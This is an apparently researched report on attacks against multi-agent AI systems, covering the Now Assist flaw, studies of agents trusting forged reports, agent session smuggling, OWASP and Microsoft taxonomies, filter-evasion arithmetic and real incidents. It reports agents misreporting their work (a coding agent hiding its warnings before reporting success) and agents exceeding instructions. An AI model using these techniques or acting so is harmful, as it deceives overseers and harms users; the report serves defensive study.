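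The agent made the consequences of the login flaws far worse. AppOmni judged the security risk from the flaws alone to be "relatively minimal". An attacker could have written to a company's support staff in an administrator's name, perhaps asking them to set up an account, but would not have received their replies. The old chatbot could do only what its developers had laid out in advance, whereas the new agent could create almost any record in response to a sentence, so an attacker posing as an administrator could use that administrator's powers through chat.

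Two vulnerability databases classify the flaw differently, and each classification covers only part of it. ServiceNow's own entry in the MITRE record lists it as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the problem with the agent. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU121325 Improper authentication in Now Assist AI Agents and Virtual Agent API* (2026) lists it as improper authentication, the problem with the login.

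The login explains the failure better than the agent does. Removing the agent would have left attackers able to pass as any employee, and the next powerful agent a company built would have restored the original danger. AI still contributed to the flaw, because ServiceNow introduced the faulty connections to let agents talk to each other. AppOmni supposes that ServiceNow wanted to make this seamless for users. A company in a hurry to connect its agents may take shortcuts with passwords that it would never accept on its main login page.

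### Do models trust agents more than people?

The Now Assist attack worked because one agent acted on another's request. If models are generally less suspicious of agents than of people, careful configuration won't fully protect companies. Several teams tested for this difference in 2025, but their results are less clear than the headline figures suggest.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In the simplest attack, a user asks the system to read a file that contains a fake error message saying the file will open only if it is run as a program. The file-reading agent reports this as a genuine error, and the orchestrator tells another agent to run the file. Triedman and colleagues call this "laundering" because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator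 as a status report from a trusted agent.

The attack ran malicious code 45% to 64% of the time when delivered through a web page, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. (Simple averages of the paper's figures for each model are higher, at 49% to 77%.) Three older kinds of prompt injection almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o never carried out the malicious action when a user openly asked for it, but it ran the code in 90% of the web attacks on MetaGPT.

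The two requests differed in content as well as sender, so the experiment can't show how much of the result was due to the model trusting its fellow agents over its user. The user asked for something plainly dangerous, whereas the fake error presented running a file as the ordinary way to read it. The experiment is still good evidence that false status reports are more effective than injected commands.

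In several tests with CrewAI, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and wrote warnings beside it. It then reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the warnings, and the orchestrator ordered it to run the code.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) claimed that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. They tried three ways of getting 18 models to install malware. A direct request worked on 17 models, an instruction hidden in a retrieved document worked on 15, and a request from another agent worked on all 18. The paper emphasises the last result.

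Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware even once in up to 18 attempts. Over 18 attempts, a model that ran it only one time in ten would have an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of being counted as vulnerable. Only three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama, resisted either of the other attacks, so the finding that models do for an agent what they otherwise refuse to do rests on those three.

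The comparison also changed more than the sender. In the test with two agents, the first agent read the poisoned document and passed on only the command, so the second agent never saw the surrounding text urging compliance, which was the most suspicious part of the attack. The second agent's only job was to execute instructions from the first. A model in that role may obey because of its job description, without any special trust in AI.

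A further test on three of the models also suggests that what the receiving agent could do mattered at least as much as who had asked. The researchers replaced the agents' general access to the computer with a tool that could only check a network connection. Direct requests and poisoned documents still got malicious commands through this tool, but requests from another agent failed every time, because the receiving agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest. If models simply trusted other agents more, requests from another agent should have remained the most dangerous. When the researchers substituted a more flexible tool, the attack through another agent worked again on all three models.

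A fair test would give the same model the same harmless request and change only the apparent sender. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) does something similar for fake user messages. It draws the attacker's tasks and the user's tasks from one pool, so a model's only reason to refuse an attacker's task is its source.

### When the agent is exactly who it says it is

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls "agent session smuggling", which does not require the malicious agent to impersonate anyone. In the demonstrations, a financial assistant asked a malicious outside research assistant for market news over A2A. Before answering, the research assistant used the open conversation to make its own requests.

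In one demonstration, a series of innocent-looking questions led the financial assistant to reveal its instructions, its tools and its conversation with the user. In the other, it bought ten shares the user had not asked for. The user would normally have seen only the news summary at the end.

Unit 42 did not report a success rate, had not seen the attack used in practice, and stressed that the attack did not reflect a flaw in A2A. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it would work. They are most useful for showing the limits of identity checks. The research assistant could have had a valid, signed card and passed every identity check, and the financial assistant would still have been wrong to accept instructions about shares from an agent that was there to supply news.

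### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested models much more capable than those of 2025. Both examined what an orchestrator does with the reports it gets from other agents, though neither exactly repeated the earlier experiments.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, examined whether an agent's label affects how far an orchestrator trusts it. Each orchestrator had four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal. The researchers could change a subagent's displayed label, such as its model family, without changing the model behind it. In one run, a user wanted to free disk space, and the orchestrator had access to a cleaning script that deleted far too much. The orchestrator let an outside subagent run the script because that subagent was labelled as part of the orchestrator's own model family. Another subagent checked the script afterwards.

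Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrators obtained the harmful subagent's response. When another subagent contradicted that response, the orchestrators still acted on it 72% of the time, averaged over 16 combinations of model and software. GPT-5.6-Sol did so 49% of the time with one agent program and 55% with another, and Kimi-K2.6 did so in every case.

The 72% applies only to runs that contained a contradiction to ignore, and these were rare. The study lists 760 runs under this failure, out of almost 28,000. Kimi-K3 ignored contradictions 92% of the time but had the lowest score for actual harm. The effect of the labels matters more to a company, because an attacker who can edit a label may gain influence without compromising the agent itself.

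Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, studied what happens in Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, when a strong model delegates its reading to a cheaper one. They wrote 180 short fictional facts and, for each, filled a folder with genuine records and at least one forgery that contradicted the fact. Each forgery could be spotted by its date, which was earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct, and by its lack of a reference line that all the genuine records had. In Claude Code, Opus 5 either searched the folder itself or relied on a report from Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the pair was GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra.

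The table shows how often each arrangement gave the forged answer.

| Product and type of forgery | Strong model reads | Weak model reads | Strong model relies on weak one | Strong model relies on equally strong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, senior archivist's note | 1% | 12% | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1% | 76% | 42% | 0% |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 17% | – | 71% | – |
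| Codex, senior archivist's note | 0% | 32% | 24% | 1% |
| Codex, several forgeries together | 55% | – | 68% | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 96% | – | 100% | – |

Delegation caused harm when a less careful model read a folder containing a forgery. It did no harm when the subagent was as strong as the orchestrator or when the folder contained no forgery. With several forgeries together, Opus 5 pointed out the missing reference line every time it read the files itself, but Haiku mentioned the problem in only 96 of its 180 reports. Opus gave the forged answer in 21 of those 96 cases, and in 54 of the 84 where Haiku omitted the warning. Even a relayed warning was therefore less effective than reading the record directly.

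The strong models reliably resisted only certain forgeries when reading alone, although the paper's abstract reports almost no errors in over 1,000 trials. Codex fell for the correction notice 96% of the time with no weaker model involved. When Wang and Mannby removed both giveaways from the notice, Claude Code gave the forged answer about 97% of the time whether it delegated or not. Delegation can therefore make an orchestrator more vulnerable only to forgeries it would have caught by reading carefully itself.

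They also ran the closest thing to a fair test of trust, giving models the same forged report, word for word, as either a subagent's result or a message from a fellow agent. The models accepted the report in 85% of cases when it was presented as a subagent's result and 46% when it was presented as a message. The way a report arrives clearly affects whether models accept it, so "trust between agents" is too broad a term for this behavior. An orchestrator may treat a result it requested as evidence and an unrequested message as opinion. The test didn't include a human user supplying the report, so it doesn't show whether models trust agents more than people.

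Explicit instructions planted in the files failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. This is an improvement on the models of 2025, which often obeyed such instructions. The successful forgeries contained no instructions and looked like records. The attack also failed in a code repository, where an orchestrator could check a claim with a single search. A help desk often has no second source to check. If a case summary states that a customer confirmed her identity by phone, the case note may be the only record of the call.

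## December 2025 to June 2026: OWASP's list and Microsoft's revised taxonomy

A month after AppOmni published its attack on Now Assist, OWASP (2025) released a list of what it considers the ten most critical security risks for agents. Microsoft's second taxonomy followed in June 2026, this time drawing on a year of attacks on working systems. Both have names for failures that Microsoft's first taxonomy had covered only in part, such as an agent overstating its authority to another agent, but they group the failures differently.

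### Who wrote OWASP's list

John Sotiropoulos, a security practitioner, chaired the work on the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, with Keren Katz as co-lead. OWASP (2025) says in its press release that the work took more than a year and involved over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers. OWASP's launch post refers to "hundreds of experts", probably because it also counts people who commented on drafts.

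A review board checked the result. It included people from the US standards body NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Cisco, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business, as well as two leaders of Microsoft's red team, Dan Jones and Pete Bryan. Bryan was the lead author of Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy, which had referred to OWASP's earlier list of threats. OWASP and Microsoft therefore did not reach their shared conclusions independently.

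### The ten entries

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on NIST's website, briefly defines each entry in OWASP's list. The table combines these definitions with the cases OWASP named when it launched the list.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Case named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker uses text to change what an agent is trying to do | EchoLeak (Microsoft Copilot) |
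| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | An agent gains authority that nobody meant it to have, perhaps through a stored credential or an inherited role | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An agent loads a poisoned or fake tool, prompt, model or outside agent while it is running | GitHub MCP exploit |
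| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Crafted text leads an agent to write or run unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | An attacker plants false knowledge in an agent's memory, reference material or current context | Gemini's memory |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and does more harm as it goes | None |
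| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because an agent's account of it is convincing | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts like a malicious insider | Replit |

The list also introduces the principle of "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, limited task. The older principle of least privilege limits what an agent can access, whereas least agency also limits what it may decide alone.

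The cases named in OWASP's launch post do not fully support its description of the ten risks as "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters". Four of the ten risks have no named case. The Gemini case was a researcher's demonstration on his own account, and Sotiropoulos credits the AutoGPT case to Positive Security, a security firm. The Replit case was a real accident, but it involved no attacker.

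Three of the four entries without a case, ASI03, ASI07 and ASI08, matter most for a cascade. Sotiropoulos illustrates them with invented scenarios. Attacks between agents had already appeared in public by then, including AppOmni's on Now Assist, but those were demonstrations. Reid and colleagues found that companies still seldom linked agents by design in mid-2026, so there may have been few incidents to name. Others may have gone unnoticed because they looked like normal work.

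### ASI06: memory and context

OWASP's memory entry is much broader than Microsoft's. It covers false content in an agent's long-term memory, in the reference documents the agent searches, and in the model's current context. Microsoft has a separate category for each of these.

A broad entry is convenient for an investigator who doesn't yet know where a false statement came from, but the repair depends on where it was stored. Ending a session clears the model's current context but not long-term memory, and correcting a company manual doesn't fix an agent's own notes. Staff who record an incident only as "ASI06" still have to find out which store the attacker reached.

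Sotiropoulos argues that more of these attacks are likely because developers increasingly adapt agents by letting them remember things instead of fine-tuning them (training the model further on chosen examples). A team can inspect the examples and test a fine-tuned model before releasing it. Memory changes while the agent is in use, so the risks of fine-tuning move from a controlled process into everyday operation.

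His example is Rehberger's attack on Gemini, which he says made the agent follow attacker-influenced behaviour "weeks later". Rehberger showed Gemini saving false facts about him, which is a weaker result. The *MemoryDojo* experiments are better evidence of delay, because agents in them often followed a planted instruction only in later sessions.

### ASI07: messages between agents

The definition of ASI07 lists three possible weaknesses in the messages agents exchange. The messages may be unencrypted, so an outsider can read them, or unauthenticated, so the receiving agent can't tell who sent them. They may also lack "semantic validation", meaning that nothing checks whether the content of a message makes sense coming from that sender.

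In Sotiropoulos's scenario, an attacker copies a real agent's description and uses it to register a fake agent. The other agents accept the fake agent and send it their coordination messages, which the attacker can read or change. This would be agent impersonation under Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy.

ASI07 also covers replay, which requires no false content. Suppose a fraud-checking agent sends a genuine message approving a £200 refund, and an attacker records it and sends it five more times. If the payment agent accepts every copy, the company loses £1,000. A signature on the message would be valid each time, so the payment agent also needs to check whether it has already acted on that approval.

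Several of the attacks demonstrated in 2025 used connections that worked properly, although the word "insecure" in ASI07's name suggests an unprotected connection. In Unit 42's tests, the malicious agent was the one the financial assistant meant to contact, so encryption and authentication would not have helped. Such attacks fall under ASI07 only because it includes semantic validation, the hardest of the three checks to automate because it depends on what each agent is for.

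OWASP's list has no separate entry for impersonation. Fake agents appear under ASI07, fake tools under ASI04, and agents that pose as others through cached credentials under ASI03. A company reviewing its defences against impersonation has to read all three.

### ASI08: a way of spreading among a list of causes

Sotiropoulos defines a cascading failure as one fault or malicious event that passes through linked agents, "amplifying harm through chained autonomous actions". The slide that should explain how this happens repeats the text on memory poisoning, presumably by mistake, but its example is clear. An agent that watches a company's network mistakes harmless traffic for the start of an attack. The agents that defend the network accept the alert and follow their automated procedures, causing an outage by shutting down services and cutting off parts of the network.

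The example works whether the original alert was a hallucination or something an attacker injected. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from a security vendor, explains that ASI08 is distinct because of how a fault spreads, whatever its origin. Most of the other nine entries describe causes of faults.

One event can therefore belong under several entries. Two of the four common patterns in PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* show the overlap:

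- Poisoned memory continues to shape an agent's plans after the original source has gone, which is also ASI06.
- A poisoned update causes other agents to act on false alerts, which could also be ASI07.

In one of the remaining patterns, an agent carries out an unsafe plan from another agent that has hallucinated. In the other, an orchestrator sends a tainted software release to every agent connected to it, which would usually also be a supply-chain failure (ASI04).

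This overlap can distort a company's statistics. If A is the set of incidents recorded under ASI06 and B the set recorded under ASI08, the number of incidents involving either is

|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|

where |A ∩ B| is the number recorded under both. With 15 incidents under ASI06, 12 under ASI08 and 9 under both, the company has had 18 incidents. Adding the two headings would give 27. A simple remedy is to keep two fields for each incident, one for how the fault began and another for how it spread, and to use ASI08 only in the second.

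The risks on OWASP's list don't always occur in the same order. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to the misuse of a tool, then to a cascade, and finally to people trusting the agents too much. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI09, the entry on misplaced trust, the trust comes before the harm. A poisoned memory leads an assistant to report that a fraudulent supplier payment meets company policy, and a finance worker approves it. Any later cascade would start from the worker's approval.

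### Why Microsoft revised its taxonomy

Microsoft gives four reasons for version 2.0. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw had become popular faster than security staff could prepare for them. MCP had become the standard way to connect models to tools, and in 2025 researchers published 99 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) for software related to it. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into real use. Finally, the red team had spent twelve months attacking deployed systems.

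Only the red team's work is direct evidence of which failures occur in agents that companies use. The growth of MCP and open-source agents means there is more to attack, but a count of published flaws is a poor measure of danger because it rises both when software gets worse and when more people look for flaws.

Microsoft announced only additions to its taxonomy and did not mention dropping any category, although some of its earlier predictions proved false. This is frustrating for anyone who built a test plan around the first version. Microsoft had predicted that impersonating an agent would probably do less harm than compromising one, and readers still can't tell whether the past year supported that prediction.

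### Seven additions

The last column of this table gives the closest entry in OWASP's list, judging by the definitions.

| New category | What goes wrong | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A component from outside brings in written instructions that change how an agent behaves | ASI04 |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal | ASI01 |
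| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions to an orchestrator that does not check | ASI03, ASI07 |
| Computer-use visual attack | Something on the screen that looks harmless to a person carries instructions for the agent | ASI01 |
| Session context contamination | Material introduced early in a session biases later steps | ASI06 |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into the protocols that connect agents to tools | ASI04 |
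| Capability or architecture disclosure | An agent reveals how it is built | None |

OWASP's agent list has no close match for disclosure, but its separate 2025 list for language-model applications includes the leakage of system prompts.

Supply chain compromise of an agent, unlike the older kind, doesn't require an attacker to change a program file. An agent reads a description of each tool to decide when and how to use it, so an attacker who alters the description can alter the agent's behaviour. A scanner that looks for malicious code may miss the attack. Microsoft also lists poisoned tool descriptions under MCP abuse, so the new categories overlap, as the old ones did. MCP abuse also includes cases where a malicious server overrides the behaviour of other servers that the company rightly trusts.

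Microsoft's "goal hijacking" is narrower than OWASP's similarly named ASI01, which covers almost any text that changes an agent's goal. In Microsoft's version, the agent is not fully compromised, and the added instructions appear to fit the job. For example, an agent reconciling a supplier's invoices might read a document stating that reconciliation includes replacing the supplier's bank details. It would still reconcile the invoices correctly, so a manager who checked only that work would see no problem.

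### Inter-agent trust escalation

An orchestrator has to decide which agent may do what, and it often bases this on what the agents report about themselves. In inter-agent trust escalation, an attacker who has compromised a weak agent uses it to obtain the powers of a stronger one:

1. The attacker compromises an agent that can do little damage, such as one that sorts incoming messages.
2. The compromised agent tells the orchestrator that it is a different agent, or that it has permissions it does not have.
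3. The orchestrator accepts the claim without checking it elsewhere.
4. The orchestrator grants the agent more access, or has another agent carry out the request.

Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy problem in older software, where an attacker misleads a program through the calls that programs make to one another. An attacker can mislead an AI agent with just an ordinary sentence.

The category combines two failures that the first taxonomy treated separately. An attacker starts with a compromise and then uses impersonation to make it more valuable.

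Microsoft recommends giving agents verifiable identities and no longer granting them permissions based on their own descriptions of their roles. The orchestrator would instead have to look up each agent's permissions in a record that the agent cannot edit.

OWASP's ASI03 includes a similar case in which the authority is real. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant's powerful GitHub access token leaks to a less privileged agent during a task handoff. An attacker then asks the second agent to make a private code repository public. That agent doesn't have to lie about its permissions because it has a working token, so a check on self-asserted roles would miss the attack. Restricting the token to the original agent would prevent it.

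The Now Assist attack does not fit neatly under trust escalation, because no agent in it made a false claim about itself. A company that tested only for false claims between agents could pass and still be vulnerable to that attack.

### Session context contamination

An agent working on a long task keeps adding to the text that the model reads. Session context contamination occurs when content that an attacker inserts early in this text biases the agent's later decisions, without any single step triggering a safety control.

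Suppose a customer mentions at the start of a support chat that the company has been moving its records to a new system and that some phone numbers are out of date. Much later, the agent finds that the number the customer is using does not match the one on file, attributes the mismatch to the move, and continues. The early remark was ordinary and contained no instruction, but it made the later mismatch look innocent.

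Unlike memory poisoning, which affects later sessions, this kind of contamination can do all its harm in a single session. But the two can overlap if the agent saves a summary of the session to memory and later relies on the false remark when serving another customer.

The difficulty of detection is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a filter gives each message a suspicion score, s, and blocks any message that scores above a limit, τ. An attacker can keep every score below the limit even though the total over n messages is high:

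s₁, s₂, …, sₙ < τ, while s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ > T

Here T is the total score at which a human reviewer would start to worry. With τ = 0.5 and T = 3, sixteen messages scoring 0.2 each would all pass the filter, but their total would be 3.2. Blocking every session with a total above 3 would also block some honest customers. A customer who sends forty messages scoring 0.1 each has a total of 4, and long complaints are not unusual at a help desk.

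A better detector would compare the agent's next action with the customer's original request and examine how the conversation led from one to the other. Microsoft found that detection required this kind of analysis across a whole session, and that most of the systems it tested lacked it.

### What a year of red teaming found

The red team defeated human approval more often than any other control. In several engagements, the team used an outside input to achieve a serious outcome, such as stealing data or moving into another system, without anyone doing more than starting the agent.

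Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way to gain access. The red team saw both injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency" and often combined them, using an injection to plant an instruction in memory. Microsoft writes that one successful injection is enough, and that the agent then spreads it to later sessions. That claim may be slightly too strong, because in the experiments on memory a stored instruction often failed to change what an agent did later.

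Session context contamination and gradual escalation were both very effective and hard to detect. Capability disclosure did less direct harm, but many of the most damaging attacks depended on first learning how the system worked, such as which tools it had, how it stored memories or when it asked for approval. The red team often got this information just by asking the agent. Revealing instructions can be more serious for an agent than for a chatbot, because it can show an attacker how the systems behind the agent are set up.

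*MemoryDojo* provides similar evidence, since its attacks became more effective when the attacking model had a description of each memory system. But the model also had feedback from practice runs, so the result can't show how much the description alone helped.

Microsoft gives all its frequencies in words, without the number of engagements or attempts, so "high frequency" could mean several things. If an attack has a 1% chance of success and the red team makes 200 independent attempts on each system, it will succeed at least once against about 87% of the systems (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Both 1% and 87% would be correct, but a company needs to know which one is being reported. The 87% figure is more relevant to a determined attacker who can try all day, and the 1% figure to a single malicious email.

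Only two of the seven new categories, session context contamination and capability disclosure, appear among the patterns that Microsoft reports. Microsoft says that operational data justified all seven, but it doesn't report how often inter-agent trust escalation worked. The red team may have encountered few systems in which one agent could grant powers to another. For now, the case for that category rests more on its logic and on outside demonstrations than on Microsoft's published data.

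### Cascades without an attacker

OWASP and Microsoft write mainly for people who defend systems against attack. In their 2025 study for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues deliberately left attackers out. They considered a single organisation that controls all its agents and asked how those agents could still fail together. They identified six failure modes:

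- *Cascading reliability failures*: agents pass on and reinforce one agent's error.
- *Inter-agent communication failures*: agents misunderstand each other or lose information.
- *Monoculture collapse*: agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- *Conformity bias*: agents agree with an error instead of checking it.
- *Deficient theory of mind*: an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or will do.
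- *Mixed motive dynamics*: agents pursue separate targets and produce a poor result overall.

In their hypothetical example of a cascade, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a sales chart as "105K units". The other agents then do their jobs properly with the wrong number. The procurement agent places rush orders for materials, the planning agent moves workers from other products and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses in three states. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions to making 94,500 units that nobody wants.

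A company might add more agents to check such a figure, but monoculture can make the extra checks almost useless. Suppose five fraud-checking agents each miss 10% of frauds. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss a given fraud is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they share a model and make identical errors, the chance is one in ten. Real agents fall somewhere in between. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

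An attacker could exploit any of these weaknesses, though the Gradient Institute's study does not cover attacks. The failure modes it describes are also useful when nobody knows whether there was an attacker, because the forecasting agent's error would have spread the same way if someone had tampered with the chart.

### Who is in a position to act

The 2026 study for the Australian government, by a team from the same institute, adds a different kind of classification. It sorts systems into three tiers by how much common governance binds the agents in them:

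| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | The agents come from the same organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations follow shared rules | The shared rules and whoever enforces them |
| Open environments | No central authority | Verification, or no trust at all |

The tier affects what a company can do about a failure. Under singular governance, the company can inspect every agent, change its permissions or switch it off. In a federated system, it can do this only to its own agents and has to rely on an agreement for the rest. In an open environment, it may not know who runs the other agents.

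Companies can easily put themselves in the wrong tier. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers is dealing with an outside agent as soon as a customer sends one. A help desk may therefore move into a federated or open environment without its owner changing anything.

The study also separates conditions from failures, which Microsoft's taxonomies tend to mix. A *risk factor* is a property of a system that makes failure more likely, such as letting agents pass work to each other without rechecking who authorised it. A *failure mode* is what can then go wrong, such as a confused deputy in this example. Monoculture and conformity bias were failure modes in the Gradient Institute's 2025 list, but in 2026 they became risk factors for a failure mode called "false consensus". This is an improvement because a company can look for risk factors before anything goes wrong.

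### One cascade under four schemes

For example, a distributor might use agents to handle customer orders. An outsider emails the order agent, and text in the email leads it to save a false delivery address for a large customer. When the customer next places an order, the order agent tells the orchestrator that the account manager has approved the new address. The orchestrator doesn't check this and has the shipping agent send the goods there. A records agent then copies the address into the customer's account, and the invoice and returns agents start using it.

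| Step | OWASP | Microsoft, version 2.0 | Gradient Institute, 2025 | Australian study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order agent saves the false address | ASI01, ASI06 | Prompt injection, memory poisoning | Outside its scope | Single-agent fault, taken as given |
| It claims that a manager approved the change | ASI03, ASI07 | Inter-agent trust escalation | Cascading reliability failure | Confused deputy |
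| The shipping agent sends the goods | ASI02, ASI08 | No separate category | Cascading reliability failure | Cascading reliability failure |
| Other agents adopt the address | ASI08 | Loss of data provenance, from version 1.0 | Cascading reliability failure | Shared-understanding drift |

Some of these matches are debatable, but the differences between the columns follow a pattern. OWASP and Microsoft are most specific about how the attacker got in and obtained authority. Microsoft adds little about how the fault then spreads, because none of its seven new categories is a cascade. The Australian studies begin where the fault leaves the first agent. "Shared-understanding drift", the 2026 term for a falsehood that agents come to treat as established fact, describes the last step better than any entry in the other schemes.

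If the order agent had invented the address, the OWASP and Microsoft entries in the first row would change completely. ASI01 and ASI06 would no longer apply, and Microsoft would class the error as a safety failure. The goods would still go to the wrong place, and the Australian columns would stay almost the same. A distributor that has just found the false address and does not yet know its source could start with those columns and consider later whether there was an attacker.

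OWASP has tried to make it easier to translate between lists. OWASP (2026) announced a new list for language-model applications, informed by thousands of real incidents, with expanded mappings to the agent list and to outside frameworks. OWASP's *Resources Library* also has a "crosswalk" that maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to the controls in established security and compliance frameworks. The distributor could use a crosswalk to look up which controls apply to a poisoned memory, but not to find out that its records agent copied the address, because that depends on how its own agents are connected.

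All the agents in this example belong to the distributor, so the example falls under singular governance and the distributor can correct every copy of the address. If the customer had its own purchasing agent, that agent could read the altered account and save the false address in its memory. The distributor could then correct all its own systems and still receive the false address with the customer's next order.

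## August 2025 to late 2026: incidents in real deployments

Reports about AI agents use "incident" for four kinds of event. A criminal attack shows what somebody thought was worth doing for gain. An authorised test shows that a real company has a weakness, although the testers chose where to look. An accident shows how much damage an agent can do without an attacker. In the fourth kind, agents that nobody had compromised have exceeded their instructions and attacked outsiders.

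| Event | Kind | What it reached | Part played by memory or false identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Criminal attack | Salesforce records at many companies, and a few email accounts | Stolen tokens let the thief pass as Drift |
| Altered nx package, August 2025 | Criminal attack | One company's whole cloud environment | Stolen tokens, then a new administrator role |
| Malicious OpenClaw skills, February 2026 | Criminal attack | The computers of anyone who installed them | Malware posed as useful add-ons |
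| Hijacked coding assistant, reported September 2026 | Criminal attack | About 100 code repositories | A poisoned package carried the company's own name |
| Prompt in a user profile, reported March 2026 | Authorised test | Private data, sent out by email | A stored prompt took effect at every login |
| Repository assistant, reported September 2026 | Authorised test | Internal source code | The assistant accepted an unproven claim of authority |
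| Accounting agent, reported September 2026 | Accident | Billing databases and live transactions | Neither |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents beyond their instructions | Production servers | Agents shared messages and files they should not have been able to share |
| myNetwork, July 2026 | Agent beyond its instructions | Attempts on two developers | The agent invented people |

### Salesloft Drift

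Drift is an AI chatbot that many companies have on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to Salesforce, where they keep sales records and support cases. Drift held an access token for each of these connections.

An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows, according to The Hacker News (2025). The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had still not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

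Next, from 8 August until at least 18 August, the thief exported support cases, user records, customer accounts and sales opportunities from many companies' Salesforce systems, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025). Larsen and colleagues, who work for Google's threat-intelligence group and for Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, think the thief mainly wanted these credentials.

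Support cases are a good place to look for secrets, because people asking for help often include more than they should. Most of the affected companies searched the stolen data themselves and warned customers whose secrets they found in tickets, according to Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*. The theft could therefore expose the password of someone who had never used Drift but whose supplier had.

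Each request carried a valid token, so Salesforce treated the thief as Drift. The thief did not have to deceive the chatbot or exploit a flaw in Salesforce. One of the thief's programs identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", a name that investigators could search for afterwards but that did not stop the export. The thief deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived.

Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue, and it revoked the tokens with Salesforce's help that day. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft's announcement told customers to reconnect Drift without indicating that their tokens had already been stolen. Google made the theft public on 26 August. Two days later it confirmed that the thief had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.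 Companies that had checked only Salesforce then had to check their other connected services too.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. By September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were.

The tokens stayed valid for 12 days after the first known theft, close to the median dwell time of 14 days that Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives for its 2025 investigations. But the intruder went undetected for more than four months after the GitHub break-in.

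### Criminals who used a company's AI tools

The same month, attackers published altered versions of nx, a software development package. These versions installed QUIETVAULT, a program that used a language-model tool already on the developer's computer to search for passwords and tokens.

The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) describes what happened to one company after QUIETVAULT stole an employee's GitHub token:

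1. Two days later, the attacker began exploring the company's GitHub environment and extracted the credentials of a service account.
2. GitHub had a trusted connection to the company's Amazon cloud, so the attacker used the service account to get temporary tokens there.
3. The tokens belonged to a role with far too many permissions. The attacker used it to create a new administrator role.

This took less than 72 hours. The attacker then copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made all the company's internal code public.

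The attacker used one stolen token to move through two identity systems, so this was a cascade. The AI tool only helped at the start, by searching for passwords, which older malware also does. The attacker needed no model for the later steps. Mandiant cites QUIETVAULT as an example of criminals using AI, but it does not regard 2025 as "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI".

A coding assistant was more involved in a case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (September 2026). An attacker broke into a software company and hijacked a developer's active session with the assistant. The assistant recommended an outside package that the attacker had poisoned, and installing it gave the attacker the developer's GitHub tokens. The attacker used them to release a worm called Shai-Hulud, which spread through about 100 internal repositories, stealing passwords and source code. Finally,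 the attacker poisoned a package published under the company's own name, and another employee installed it.

Mandiant does not explain why the assistant recommended the package. The attacker may have manipulated the model, or may have poisoned a package the model would have suggested anyway. Better resistance to prompt injection might have helped only in the first case. Mandiant also does not say how long the attack lasted or who discovered it.

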